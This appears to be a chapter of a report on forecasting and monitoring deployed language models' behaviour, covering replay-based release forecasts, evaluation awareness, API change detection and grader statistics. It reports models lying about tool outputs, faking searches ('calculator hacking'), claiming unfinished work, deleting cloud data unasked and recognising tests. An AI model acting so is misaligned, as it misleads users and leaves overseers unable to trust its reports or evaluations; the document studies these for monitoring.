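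Simulation can also rank models when the differences between them are large, provided that the order of presentation is random and several simulators agree. Zhou and colleagues suggest comparing many systems this way, then having people repeat a smaller set of easy and hard tasks to see whether the ranking holds. Suh and colleagues' results suggest that a model trained with one simulator should also be tested with simulators not used in its training. A large drop in its score is a sign that it has adapted to the quirks of the simulator it was trained with.

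Simulated users are a poor basis for estimating how common a behaviour is, how it affects a particular group, or how strongly people will react to it. Deployment simulation avoids part of the problem by replaying real users' messages, but it stops at the model's next response.

In Hardt's recursion, the strength of people's reactions can determine whether a loop settles, so simulated users who react even slightly too weakly could make a runaway loop look safe. The comparisons with people described here tested single-session conversations or survey answers. None tested whether simulated users change over months as people do, although studying long-term effects is one of the main reasons for using them.

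## Replaying real conversations to forecast a release

OpenAI published deployment simulation, its method of replaying real users' messages, in June 2026, after testing it on about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations.

### From old conversations to a forecast

Williams and colleagues at OpenAI describe five steps:

1. *Sample openings.* The developer picks user messages at random from recent conversations with the current model. It keeps each conversation up to and including that message and discards the rest.
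2. *Write new responses.* The unreleased model answers each opening, in conditions as close as possible to those of the real product.
3. *Audit.* Automated auditing software searches the new responses for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has tracked before.
4. *Estimate rates.* The developer fixes the instructions for a grader for each behaviour. The share of responses that the grader flags is the forecast.
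5. *Release and measure again.* If the model is released, the same graders label a sample of its real conversations.

An opening can include several earlier exchanges, so the new model often continues a conversation that its predecessor began.

How often a model shows a behaviour depends on both the model and the conversations it receives, and a replay runs the new model on the old model's conversations. The forecast can be wrong if the conversations change after the release, or if the model behaves differently in the replay than in the product.

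The conversations came from four deployments between August 2025 and March 2026: the "Thinking" versions of GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, which reason before answering. All were from users who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models, and they excluded business accounts, temporary chats and conversations with attached files. The team tracked 20 behaviours. Eleven were kinds of disallowed content, such as hate, and the others included inventing a tool's output and claiming to have finished a task without doing it.

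The forecasts for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 were retrospective. For GPT-5.4, the team registered forecasts in March 2026, before the release. In April, after the release, it replaced them with forecasts from a more realistic simulation. No one on the team had yet looked at the real rates.

### How accurate the forecasts were

OpenAI's older method, Challenging Prompts, uses real prompts that made earlier models misbehave. Because these prompts are deliberately hard, a model's score on them doesn't measure how often it misbehaves in ordinary use, but comparing two models' scores should show which one will misbehave more. The scores cover nine kinds of disallowed content, which gives 27 changes over three releases. In 13 of these, the real rate rose or fell by a factor of at least 1.5. Deployment simulation predicted the direction correctly in 12 of the 13, and Challenging Prompts in 7.

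Three of the older method's six misses concerned extremism, where every model had a perfect score, so the method could not predict any change. Over all 27 changes, the gap was smaller, with the simulation getting 20 right and the older method 16. The simulation's advantage was therefore clearest on large changes, which matter most when deciding on a release.

Forecasting the rates themselves is harder. Across 60 forecasts, the correlation between forecast and real rates was 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports a median error of a factor of 1.5, so a typical forecast for a behaviour with a real rate of 10 would be about 15 or 6.7.

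The correlation is less impressive than it looks. GPT-5.4's real rates ranged from about 2 to 322 per 100,000 turns, so any forecast that separates common behaviours from rare ones will correlate strongly with them. Calculated from the published rates, the correlation for GPT-5.4 alone is 0.88 for the simulation and 0.87 for a forecast that assumes GPT-5.2's rates would continue.

In the formal test, the simulation did no better overall than that assumption. The test scored each forecast by the probability it gave to the number of cases graders later found. The simulation scored better on 11 of 20 behaviours but slightly worse on average (p = 0.66). The p-value means that randomly swapping the two methods' scores within each behaviour would favour the simulation at least as much as the real result did 66% of the time.

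The table shows some of the best and worst forecasts, per 100,000 turns.

| Behaviour | GPT-5.2, real | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Asking for needless confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Encouraging emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

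The simulation correctly predicted that lying about tools would triple, but its poor forecast for fabricated facts cancelled out that gain. The largest error was for calculator hacking, in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had run a search. The simulation predicted a steep fall from GPT-5.2's rate, but the real rate tripled, leaving the forecast 21 times too low. Williams and colleagues write that errors of this size limit how far one can rely on the method in its current form. Even without calculator hacking, the simulation would still be slightly behind overall.

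The paper points out that the simulation did better where rates had changed. It was closer than the assumption of no change for 8 of the 11 behaviours whose rates moved by a factor of 1.5 or more, and for only 3 of the other 9. Part of this pattern follows from how the behaviours are grouped, because the assumption of no change is always wrong by a factor of at least 1.5 in the first group. A developer also doesn't know before the release which group each behaviour will fall into.

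Before the team corrected a copying error, the overall average had favoured the simulation, though not significantly (p = 0.20). The registered rate of fabricated facts for GPT-5.2 was 74 instead of 267.7, which made the assumption of no change look much worse than it was. The team also fixed a mistake that had weakened the Challenging Prompts forecasts. The simulation still beat those forecasts on average (p = 0.047), but the paper doesn't treat this result as confirmatory because the team made the correction after seeing the outcomes.

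### Where the errors came from

To separate the two sources of error, the team also had GPT-5.4 answer openings from its own real traffic. Let F be the forecast, from GPT-5.4 answering GPT-5.2's openings. Let S be the rate when GPT-5.4 answers its own openings in the simulation, and A its actual rate in ChatGPT. Then

F/A = (F/S) × (S/A)

F and S differ only in the openings, so F/S measures the effect of a shift in conversations. S and A differ in the environment, meaning the software and tools around the model, so S/A measures how faithfully the simulation reproduces the product. The two errors can cancel. For example, if F/S is 0.8 and S/A is 1.25, then F/A is 1 and the forecast is right, but only by luck.

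Differences between the simulated environment and the real product caused most of the largest errors. If the simulation had reproduced the product perfectly, the largest error for any behaviour would have been a factor of about 2.5, so these differences must account for at least a factor of eight in the error for calculator hacking. The team suspects the main cause was that it generated the replays with different software from what ChatGPT runs on, and says it has since fixed this. If the team is right, the worst failures came from engineering faults and do not show that old conversations are a poor guide to new ones.

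Later results partly support this. For the *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), OpenAI replayed GPT-5.5 on its own traffic and compared the results with that model's real rates. The median error was a factor of 1.2 for disallowed content and 1.5 for misaligned behaviour. Several of the misaligned-behaviour errors were too large to be due to chance.

The improvements changed the simulation so much that OpenAI couldn't fairly check the forecasts it had published for GPT-5.5, so the fifth step of the method failed for that release. For GPT-5.6 Sol, the largest model in the new series, the company simulated both the old and the new model on the same openings and compared the results, which cancels any bias that affects both models equally. The replays of GPT-5.6 Sol contained no calculator hacking, but this is reassuring only if the rebuilt simulation now reproduces that behaviour when a model has it.

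Shifts in the openings remain harder to fix. Williams and colleagues tracked weekly rates for GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 and found that the median behaviour's rate varied more during one model's deployment than from one model to the next, though the largest changes were bigger between models. Some of the variation within a deployment came from new system prompts and other adjustments rather than from changes in what users asked.

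The finding still suggests using the most recent conversations available. The GPT-5.2 openings came from 11 December to 31 January, a period that included the holidays and ended almost six weeks before the March traffic they were meant to predict. The team chose long periods to cover a wider range of uses, but now thinks recent data might have been better.

Rare behaviours are a separate problem because a sample may not contain any. OpenAI puts the detection limit in its experiments at about 1 in 200,000 messages. A failure that happens once in ten million conversations has about a 10% chance of appearing in a replay of one million.

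The audit for unknown behaviours has had only one real test, calculator hacking, which first appeared with GPT-5.1. In retrospect, the audit would have found it before release. The behaviour was fairly common in that model, so this is limited evidence that the audit would catch something rarer.

### Replaying work that uses tools

A coding agent may make hundreds of tool calls in a task, and each result depends on files and services that have changed since the original conversation. Running an unreleased model on the live systems would risk the harms the developer wants to forecast. Williams and colleagues therefore used another language model to simulate the tools' responses. They tested this on about 120,000 tasks that OpenAI staff had given to Codex.

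When the tool simulator had no extra help, a judge model comparing a real and a simulated continuation of the same task mistook the simulated one for the real one only 11.6% of the time. The team then gave the simulator the original conversation, a copy of the code from that time, a database of past tool results, and read-only access to network services. The rate rose to 49.5%, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

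In at least one case, this kind of replay correctly predicted that GPT-5.6 Sol would take seriously misaligned actions, such as deleting cloud data without asking, more often than GPT-5.5. OpenAI reports that monitoring of its internal traffic then found increases of similar size. However, some of the replayed conversation openings came from staff already using a near-final version of GPT-5.6 Sol, which made the forecast easier than one based only on the old model's traffic.

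### Whether models recognise a replay

A model that recognises a test may behave better than it would with real users. Replays should reduce this recognition, called evaluation awareness, because the user's messages are real. Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.2 produce three kinds of conversation, then asked separate copies of the model whether each was real use or an evaluation. They also searched GPT-5.2's written reasoning for metagaming, their term for thoughts about how someone would grade or monitor the model.

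| Source of the conversation | Identified as an evaluation | Metagaming in the reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Real traffic | 5.38% | 0.12% |
| Replays | 5.12% | 0.076% |
| Ordinary tests | 98.9% to 100% | 0.84% to 76% |

The ordinary tests ranged from public maths and coding problems to private scenarios designed to elicit deception. GPT-5.2 seems to have recognised them from obvious signs, such as exam-style questions or a request for a file called "solution.py". The real conversations it mistook for evaluations mostly involved people trying out the chatbot or asking for help with schoolwork.

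In this experiment, GPT-5.2 answered openings from its own traffic, but a newer model has to continue conversations that an older one began. In tool-based work, it also has to work with simulated tool results. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a replay of 54,218 internal Codex tasks under those conditions. GPT-6 Astra's reasoning showed evaluation awareness in 9.6% of tasks and GPT-5.6 Sol's in 2.8%, compared with 0.76% in the original traffic. The original traffic came from a mix of models, so the comparison with 0.76% is rough, but the two replay figures come from the same tasks. Replays that trigger little evaluation awareness in one model may therefore trigger more in the next.

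The awareness that Astra expressed doesn't appear to explain its better behaviour. Astra received 34 flags for serious misalignment, 53% fewer than the 73 for GPT-5.6 Sol. When OpenAI excluded every task in which either model had shown awareness, the reduction was about 57%. OpenAI also found almost identical rates of metagaming in replays and real use. But the same system card reports that Astra's reasoning reveals less about its misbehaviour than earlier models' reasoning did, so an absence of suspicious thoughts is weaker evidence than it used to be.

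### A public substitute

Outside researchers can't replay ChatGPT's private conversations, but they can use the public WildChat dataset. Williams and colleagues took 100,000 WildChat conversations, had GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 rewrite the final response, and compared the rates of various behaviours with the real rates in ChatGPT. The forecasts were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for forecasts from recent private data. The WildChat forecasts correctly predicted which of two models would show more of a given behaviour 63.9% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

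That is surprisingly good for conversations two to three years old, though an auditor would still get the comparison wrong more than a third of the time. *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) extended the test to five OpenAI models. The correlation between forecast and real rates was 0.65, and 95% of forecasts were within a factor of about 11 of the real rate. Replaying WildChat conversations also elicited calculator hacking in GPT-5.1 at a rate similar to the real one, even though the behaviour didn't exist when people wrote those messages.

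The forecasts were much worse for behaviours connected with tools and longer tasks, such as claiming to work in the background. WildChat has few conversations of that kind. About two-thirds of the sampled conversations had at most two user messages, and 3% contained only a greeting.

Outsiders usually can't see a model's full reasoning. Hiding it from the grader raised the average error for misaligned behaviours only from a factor of 3.6 to 4.0, but the error for concealed uncertainty roughly tripled, presumably because a confident answer looks the same whether or not the model had doubts.

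A public dataset also lets researchers compare models from different companies. Sheahan and Carroll replayed 10,000 WildChat prompts with 15 models from four developers and used GPT-5.4 to flag anything it judged misaligned. For the 11 models with scores on both tests, the ranking almost matched that of Petri, an Anthropic tool that uses artificial conversations to provoke serious misconduct. The researchers don't know whether this is because everyday chats reveal something about a model's tendency towards serious misconduct or because Petri's overall score mostly reflects everyday failings.

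The team also acknowledges that an OpenAI judge might favour OpenAI's models. Repeating the test with OpenAI's o3 as judge barely changed the order, but that can't rule out a bias that both judges share. The team could check the results for OpenAI's models against real traffic, but nobody has done this for the other companies' models.

### What one replayed response leaves out

A replay ends before the user can react to the new model. The user wrote every message in the opening either before any model had answered or in reply to the older model, so the new model can't have influenced them. In a real conversation, the user and the model influence each other. Kirk and colleagues, for example, found that people and chatbots raised each other's relationship-seeking from turn to turn.

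Williams and colleagues report that in early experiments, simulating several turns didn't meaningfully improve their estimates. This finding is useful for the 20 behaviours they tracked, many of which can occur in a single answer. But they didn't track sycophancy, whose effects may build up over many conversations.

Adding a simulated user lets the conversation continue but brings back the problem of realism. In OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), an August update to the July system card, simulated users held long, deliberately difficult conversations with a new version of GPT-5.6 Sol. The new version's share of safe responses on self-harm was 90.1%, down from 96.7% for the model it replaced. OpenAI saw no such increase in bad responses when it tried the new version with real users. Both results may be right, since difficult conversations are rare in ordinary use. OpenAI said it would investigate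 the difference.

Users can also change what they bring to the chatbot. In the earlier example of flattery, the overall rate rose from 195 to 385 per 100,000 turns because people's own writing made up more of the traffic. If the new model's praise had attracted those extra writers, a perfect replay of the old traffic would have forecast 195, missing about half of the flattery even though it measured the model correctly on that traffic.

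The ratio F/S gives some idea of how much such changes mattered for GPT-5.4. GPT-5.4's own openings contain its earlier replies and people's responses to them, and also reflect any change in who was using it and why. Together, these changed no behaviour's rate by more than a factor of about 2.5. But the measurements covered only the second and third weeks after release, which is too early to detect slow changes in habits or beliefs. The ratio also can't separate changes that GPT-5.4 caused from those that would have happened anyway.

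Replay can show even less about the effects of retraining. Nobody rates a replayed answer, copies it into a web page or comes back the next day because of it, so replay produces none of the data that would shape a later model. It covers only the output link of a feedback loop. To find out how a new model changes its users, a company could give the old and new models to comparable groups over the same weeks, then have the new model answer the openings of conversations from both groups. Any difference in its behaviour between the two sets would come from how the two models had changed the conversations.

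## Detecting that a deployed model has changed

After a release, a model may start to answer the same inputs differently, or a behaviour may become more common across the inputs the model now receives. A behaviour can become rarer on the same inputs and still become more common overall. In the earlier flattery example, suppose an update halves the rate on turns about users' own writing from 2,000 to 1,000 per 100,000 and leaves it at 100 on other turns, while the share of turns about users' writing grows from 5% to 15%. The model now flatters less on identical prompts, but the rate across all traffic rises from 195 to 235 per 100,000.

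Each question therefore needs its own measurement. Repeating a fixed set of prompts isolates changes in the answers, but doesn't measure how often people send such prompts. Grading a sample of live conversations measures what users receive, but can't by itself show whether a change came from the model or from the traffic.

### Repeated prompts and the ChatGPT study of 2023

*How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (2023) is the best-known study with repeated prompts, though it is now mainly of historical interest. Chen, Zaharia and Zou gave the same prompts to the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. GPT-4's accuracy at telling prime from composite numbers fell from 84.0% to 51.1%, while GPT-3.5's rose from 49.6% to 76.2%. The share of GPT-4's programs that ran without edits fell from 52% to 10%.

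Much of the apparent decline in programming came from a change in format. The June version wrapped its code in quotation marks that display neatly in a chat window but stop the code from running. With the extra text removed, GPT-4's success rate rose from 52% for the earlier version to 70% for the June version, but the test had only 50 problems, so the rise could be due to chance.

The first version of the study tested only primes. *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*, a critique of that version, added 500 composite numbers without small factors. It found that GPT-4 almost always guessed "prime" in March and "composite" in June, so its behaviour had changed without any loss of ability. The March score of 84.0% comes from a revised test with 500 primes and 500 composites, but those composites were easier to identify, because about two-thirds of the composites in the range end in an even digit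 or a 5. A model that called numbers with those endings composite and all others prime would score about 84%, so the March score is weak evidence that GPT-4 could ever do the task.

Chen and colleagues also asked each version the same questions twice, a control that many later studies lack. Between March and June, 27% of GPT-3.5's answers to opinion questions changed. When the same version was asked twice, 2.8% of answers differed in March and 7.0% in June, so randomness explains only a small part of the change. *ChatLog* (2023) repeated its questions monthly and daily, which can help date a change as well as detect it.

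### Testing whether an API still serves the same model

Developers usually access a model through an API, an interface that lets their software send prompts and receive answers. The provider may alter the model without changing the model's name. For example, it might quantize the weights, which means storing them less precisely, to save money.

*Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) treats detecting a change as a two-sample test. The auditor collects answers to the same prompts from a reference model and from the API, then tests whether both sets could have come from the same distribution. The reference answers can come from a copy of the published weights if the model is open, but have to come from earlier queries to the same API if it is closed.

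The test compares how similar answers are within each set and between the two. If W₁ and W₂ are the average similarities within the sets and B is the average similarity between them, the distance is

W₁ + W₂ − 2B

Suppose the old model answers "yes" to a yes-or-no question 80% of the time and the new model does so 50% of the time. Two answers from the old model match with probability 0.68, two from the new model with probability 0.5, and one from each with probability 0.5. The distance is the sum of the first two probabilities minus twice the third, or 0.68 + 0.5 − 2(0.5) = 0.18. It would be 0 for identical models. For longer answers, Gao and colleagues count the positions at which two texts have the same token.

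Small samples from an unchanged model also differ a little, so the auditor can shuffle the answers between the sets many times and count how often the shuffled sets are at least as far apart as the originals. If that happens less than 5% of the time, the test reports a change. This limits false alarms to 5% of tests on an unchanged model.

With 25 prompts and an average of ten answers to each, the test detected quantization and hidden watermarks with a median power (the chance of detecting a real change) of 77.4%. Gao and colleagues then tested 31 endpoints through which nine companies offered four Llama models, and 11 differed from the weights Meta had published. They limited false alarms to 1% per endpoint, and each audit cost less than a dollar.

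The method is less dependable than these figures suggest. In *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025), it detected quantization in smaller models less than 20% of the time, and usually only about 5% of the time, which is about as often as a test at the 5% significance level flags an unchanged model. Running the same model on different software could also produce large distances, because the outputs really did differ even though no one had substituted the model.

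Newer methods can detect much smaller changes at much lower cost. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) describes a test that sends the letter "x" and records the probabilities the model gives to its most likely first tokens. These probabilities vary slightly between requests, so the test compares averages. It can detect a single step of fine-tuning, and hourly checks would cost about $0.14 a year, compared with $146 for Gao and colleagues' test.

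The team monitored 189 endpoints hourly for more than four months and found 37 suspected changes, 34 of them in models with published weights. There were none on the 19 OpenAI endpoints. When the team asked providers about earlier suspected changes, two replied that they couldn't share details, so most of the 37 remain unconfirmed. Only 23% of the endpoints the team could reach on OpenRouter, a gateway to many providers, returned the necessary probabilities.

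Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026), in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, avoid that requirement by searching for prompts where the two most likely first tokens are almost equally probable. At the lowest randomness setting, the model alternates between the two tokens, and a tiny change to its weights makes it settle on one. The method collects 50 reference answers to each of five such prompts, then three new answers at every check.

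If two tokens are exactly tied, an unchanged model gives the same one in all three answers to a prompt with probability 2 × (1/2)³, or 25%. This would happen on all five prompts at once in only about one in a thousand checks. In live monitoring, the researchers also required a shift to last at least four days. They found eight such changes on 53 endpoints in 23 days. One provider's public changelog confirmed that it had replaced one of the models with another.

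On a benchmark of deliberately small changes, this method scored 0.90, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect separation of changed from unchanged models. A test using log probabilities scored 0.915 on an earlier version of the benchmark. But a test that detects one step of fine-tuning will also flag changes that no user would notice. In Gao and colleagues' audit, the distance between two versions of a model explained only 39% of the variation in how much the two differed in coding accuracy.

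*DiFR* (2025) describes a variant that needs only one answer per prompt from the API but typically 100 from a reference copy, so it works only when the auditor can run the model. *AgentProv* (2026) describes another, which compares the tools an agent chooses instead of the text it writes.

### From a changed output to a changed behaviour

Prompts can show whether a particular behaviour has changed only if they elicit it. For *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, Kaplan (2026) wrote 30 questions, each in six wordings, about whether a model would take more resources or access than its task needs. He first compared two samples from the same model, which should show no difference. He then fine-tuned copies of the model on medical advice containing known shares of subtly harmful answers, to learn how small a shift the questions could detect.

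The smallest change the test could detect was a few percentage points, which is precise for a test of this kind but still amounts to a few thousand cases per 100,000. Such a test can detect a behaviour that occurs in 10 of 100,000 ordinary turns only if its prompts provoke that behaviour far more often than ordinary use does.

Whether a test detects a change can also depend on the model's settings. When one of Kaplan's models reasoned before answering, its answers looked normal even after training in which 75% of the advice was harmful. With reasoning switched off, the same weights produced steadily worse answers as the harmful share grew. A company that tests only the default setting could therefore miss a change that appears when someone turns reasoning down to save money.

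A deployed model's settings can change while its name stays the same. *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) found that a Claude model's behavior changed over time, although its maker documents the model's identifier as a fixed snapshot. In June the model used its reasoning mode on 59% of repeated questions, and in a later configuration it used it on all of them. One component of its answering bias halved while another stayed the same, so a single average could have hidden the change.

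### How much live traffic a comparison needs

For live traffic, a developer labels a random sample of turns from each period with a frozen grader, whose underlying model, instructions and threshold stay the same. If the developer has to replace the grader, the new one should also relabel the old sample. If the grader runs on someone else's API, relabelling some old responses from time to time shows whether it has changed.

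Rare behaviours require large samples. Let p₁ and p₂ be the rates in two periods. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the 5% level, the number of turns needed in each period is about

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (p₁ + p₂) / (p₂ − p₁)²

The 1.96 sets the false-alarm rate at 5%, and the 0.84 sets the power at 80%. For a rise from 10 to 20 cases per 100,000, p₁ + p₂ is 0.0003 and p₂ − p₁ is 0.0001, so n is 7.84 × 30,000, or about 235,000 turns. The developer would expect about 24 cases in the first period and 47 in the second.

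| Rate per 100,000 turns | Turns needed in each period |
|---|---|
| 100 to 200 | 24,000 |
| 10 to 20 | 235,000 |
| 2 to 4 | 1.2 million |
| 10 to 12 | 4.3 million |

ChatGPT has enough traffic to detect the change in any row of this table, although grading that traffic costs money. A business whose chatbot handles 10,000 turns a day would need more than three weeks of complete traffic on each side of the change to detect a doubling from 10 to 20.

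The formula assumes turns are independent. If the sample contains five turns from each conversation and the behaviour has a correlation of 0.25 within conversations, the required number of turns doubles. The formula also accounts only for sampling error, but OpenAI found that real rates varied considerably during a single model's deployment. Developers therefore need a record of normal weekly variation before they can judge whether a rise is unusual.

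### How grader errors hide a change

Graders make mistakes, and for rare behaviours even a very low false-positive rate matters. The rate at which a grader flags turns is

sensitivity × true rate + false-positive rate × (1 − true rate)

Suppose the grader catches 90% of real cases (its sensitivity) and wrongly flags 50 of every 100,000 harmless turns. If the true rate is 10 per 100,000 turns, the grader flags 9 real cases and 50 false ones, or 59 in total. If the true rate doubles to 20, it flags 18 real cases and 50 false ones, or 68. The doubling therefore appears as a 15% rise in flags, and detecting it takes about 1.2 million turns per period instead of the 235,000 needed with an error-free grader.

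*Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026) gives a similar example for content moderation. When 0.1% of items break the rules and the labelling model wrongly flags 0.1% of the rest, about half of its flags are false alarms.

If the grader's error rates are known, one can calculate the true rate from the flagged rate. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) gives the standard correction, which here means subtracting 50 from the flagged rate and dividing the result by 0.9. This recovers the true rates of 10 and 20, but it doesn't remove the noise that the false positives added. The error rates are also estimates, and people would have to check about 200,000 harmless turns to see just 100 false positives from this grader. In one comparison in *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer* (2026), the uncertainty left after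 correction was wide enough to include no difference.

Kaplan argues that a grader's blind spots matter less for detecting change, since errors that stay the same before and after cancel out. In the example, subtracting 59 from 68 does cancel the 50 false positives. But the argument depends on the grader making the same errors on both models' text. If a new writing style raised the false positives from 50 to 59 while the true rate stayed at 10, the flagged rate would also rise from 59 to 68. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) notes that reusing one set of error estimates for several models requires the same assumption. A developer can test this assumption by having people label a fresh sample from each new version.

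Having people review every turn the grader flags often takes less work. If they remove all the false positives, a true doubling appears as a rise from 9 to 18, which takes about 260,000 turns per period to detect. The reviewers would read only the 150 to 180 flagged turns in each period.

Human reviewers who read only flagged turns won't find the cases that the grader missed. *Catching One in Five* (2026) describes an automated judge in a live transaction-handling system that caught only about a fifth of the known kinds of failure. On one set of data it flagged nothing, so the true rate couldn't be estimated from its flags. To find missed cases, people have to read some unflagged turns, preferably from situations where the behaviour is most likely.

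### Slow drift and many behaviours at once

Comparing each week with the one before can miss a gradual change. A rate that grows by 3% a week doubles in about 24 weeks, although no single week's increase is large enough to detect. The log-probability monitoring had this weakness because it compared adjacent windows of 24 samples. The method based on tied tokens instead compares every check with the original reference sample.

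*Robustness of Chatbot LLM Judgments of Presidential Actions and Hypothetical Reforms* (2026) shows both kinds of change in chatbots that rated the same items every day in a newly shuffled order. For most chatbots, ratings of presidential actions differed by only 0.06 to 0.14 points more when they were made 25 days apart than when they were made one day apart. For Mistral, the difference grew from 0.67 points at one day apart to about 1.0 at 25 days, mostly because of a single change to its system in the middle of the month. A minority of the rated actions accounted for much of the drift.

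A cumulative sum (CUSUM) chart, introduced in 1954, adds up small excesses over time. Suppose a developer grades 100,000 turns a week and normally finds 10 cases. Each week, the developer adds the number of cases above 12 to a running total, or subtracts the number below 12, and never lets the total fall below zero. If the true rate rises to 15 cases a week, the total grows by about 3 a week and reaches an alarm limit of 15 after about five weeks. A single week with 15 cases would be weak evidence of a change, because at least that many occur by chance in about 8% of normal weeks.

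Testing many behaviours produces more false alarms. With 20 independent behaviours, each tested at the 5% level, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. Repeating the tests every week would produce about one false alarm a week. The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5% by the number of tests. Gao and colleagues used it for their three sets of prompts. For 20 behaviours the threshold becomes 0.25%, and detecting a rise from 10 to 20 then takes about 448,000 turns per period instead of 235,000.

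Combining the measurements into one score avoids repeated tests, but it can hide a change. In Kaplan's preliminary run with seven kinds of behaviour, the overall score didn't change even though two of the seven had clearly shifted. A developer could reserve a strict threshold for automatic decisions, such as withdrawing a version, and treat weaker signals as reasons to collect more data.

Graders also can't count a behaviour that nobody has defined. People noticed GPT-5.1's creature words before OpenAI measured them. Two-sample tests don't need a definition, but they indicate only that something is different. Comparing word frequencies, answer lengths and refusals between versions can suggest what has changed. Keeping a random sample of old responses is at least as useful, because once someone has described a new behaviour, a grader can search the sample to find when it began.

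### What outsiders can see and what official guidance asks for

Outsiders can repeat prompts through an API, but without the company's logs they can't measure how often a behaviour occurs in the model's real traffic. Replaying WildChat gives them realistic prompts, but those prompts are years old. Even thorough API tests may miss changes in the consumer product, which has its own system prompt and may add memory. In 2025, altered system prompts changed the behaviour of Grok on X three times. xAI blamed rogue employees for two of the changes and a bad update for the third. Outsiders who tested the API without those system prompts wouldn't have seen the changes.

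Providers can also defeat a test, deliberately or not. A provider could recognise the monitoring prompts and answer them with the old model, although Chauvin and colleagues think the damage to its reputation would deter it. In September 2025, OpenAI began requiring at least 16 tokens of output from its GPT-4.1 models on OpenRouter. This blocked one-token tests on OpenRouter but not on OpenAI's own API.

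Official guidance leaves most of the technical choices open. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), a report from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), draws on 87 papers and three workshops with more than 200 experts. It divides monitoring into six areas: whether the system still works as intended, whether its infrastructure is reliable, how people interact with it, security, legal compliance and large-scale effects on society.

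The report describes problems but sets no requirements. Experts told NIST that they lacked performance baselines, agreed thresholds for action and reliable labels to check a system's outputs against. They also found drift hard to detect and long-term tracking expensive. How often to monitor is still an open question, and one participant asked, "Does continuous really mean continuous?" For US federal agencies, the report refers to continuous-monitoring requirements in a separate government memo, M-25-21.

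Rao and colleagues also list feedback between people and AI systems as a research gap, including how users change their behaviour as they use a system. They report that companies have little incentive to share monitoring data and may be legally unable to share activity logs that contain personal information. A company could still publish behaviour rates, along with the number of turns sampled, the grader's measured error rates and the dates covered, without revealing any conversations. NIST's report doesn't require companies to publish any of this.

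## Finding the cause of a change

Suppose a behaviour rises from 10 to 26 cases per 100,000 turns in the month after a release. At least seven things could cause such a rise, the most obvious being the new model. Testing each one requires a comparison in which only that thing differs.

| Possible cause | Comparison that isolates it |
|---|---|
| New weights | Old and new weights answer the same messages, with the same system prompt, software and settings |
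| New system prompt | The same weights answer the same messages under the old and new system prompts |
| Memory | The same accounts' messages get answers with memory on and with memory off |
| Serving fault | The same weights answer the same messages on the suspect servers and on a sound installation |
| Different users | Rates before and after the release among people who used the product in both periods |
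| Adapted users | Messages from comparable people whom the developer randomly assigned to the old or the new model |
| Changed grader | The current grader relabels stored responses from before the rise |

The grader is the easiest to check. If the current grader also flags 26 cases per 100,000 in the old responses, the behaviour hasn't changed. The two kinds of change in users are the hardest to tell apart. Following the same people removes the effect of newcomers, but those people may have changed because of the model or because of something else, such as a new job. Random assignment is the reliable way to separate the model's effect from other causes.

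OpenAI worked through a similar list in October 2025, after weeks of complaints that its coding agent Codex had got worse. *Ghosts in the Codex Machine* (Tibo, 2025) describes how a team tested each type of hardware, every version of the command-line program since 0.40, and two months of prompt changes. Some older machines gave slightly worse results, so the team removed them. A software fault made the model switch languages mid-sentence in fewer than 0.25% of sessions. The prompt changes had done no harm. Users were also connecting more external tools than before, and a growing share of sessions used compaction, in which the model summarises a long conversation and continues from the summary. Performance fell with each compaction. The team found no single large fault that explained the complaints.

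### Serving faults and product changes at Anthropic

Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* describes a shift that had clear technical causes. On 5 August 2025, the company's software began sending 0.8% of requests for the model Claude Sonnet 4 to servers meant for much longer inputs. A routine change on 29 August made this more common, and in the worst hour, on 31 August, it affected 16% of these requests. Meanwhile, a second bug put Thai or Chinese characters into answers to English questions, and a third disrupted the step that picks out the most likely next tokens.

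The decline was not part of a feedback loop, because nothing Claude had written led to the bugs. The recovery did depend on users' reactions, since their reports prompted the investigation.

Finding the bugs took weeks. Anthropic's tests missed the problem, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. Privacy rules limited which conversations engineers could read. Each bug produced different symptoms on different platforms, so the reports seemed to contradict each other. Splitting the traffic by platform would have helped diagnose the routing fault, which never affected more than 0.18% of Sonnet 4 requests on Amazon Bedrock.

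A second episode, in spring 2026, affected the coding agent Claude Code. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* again identifies three causes, none of them in the weights:

- On 4 March, the company lowered the default reasoning effort because users had complained about long delays. It reversed this on 7 April after they complained about quality.
- From 26 March to 10 April, a bug kept deleting Claude's earlier reasoning in sessions that had been idle for over an hour. Two unrelated experiments made it harder for staff to reproduce.
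- On 16 April, a new line in the system prompt limited the length of answers. Several weeks of testing had shown no harm. Staff later removed lines one at a time and ran a broader set of tests, one of which showed a 3% drop in performance. They withdrew the change on 20 April.

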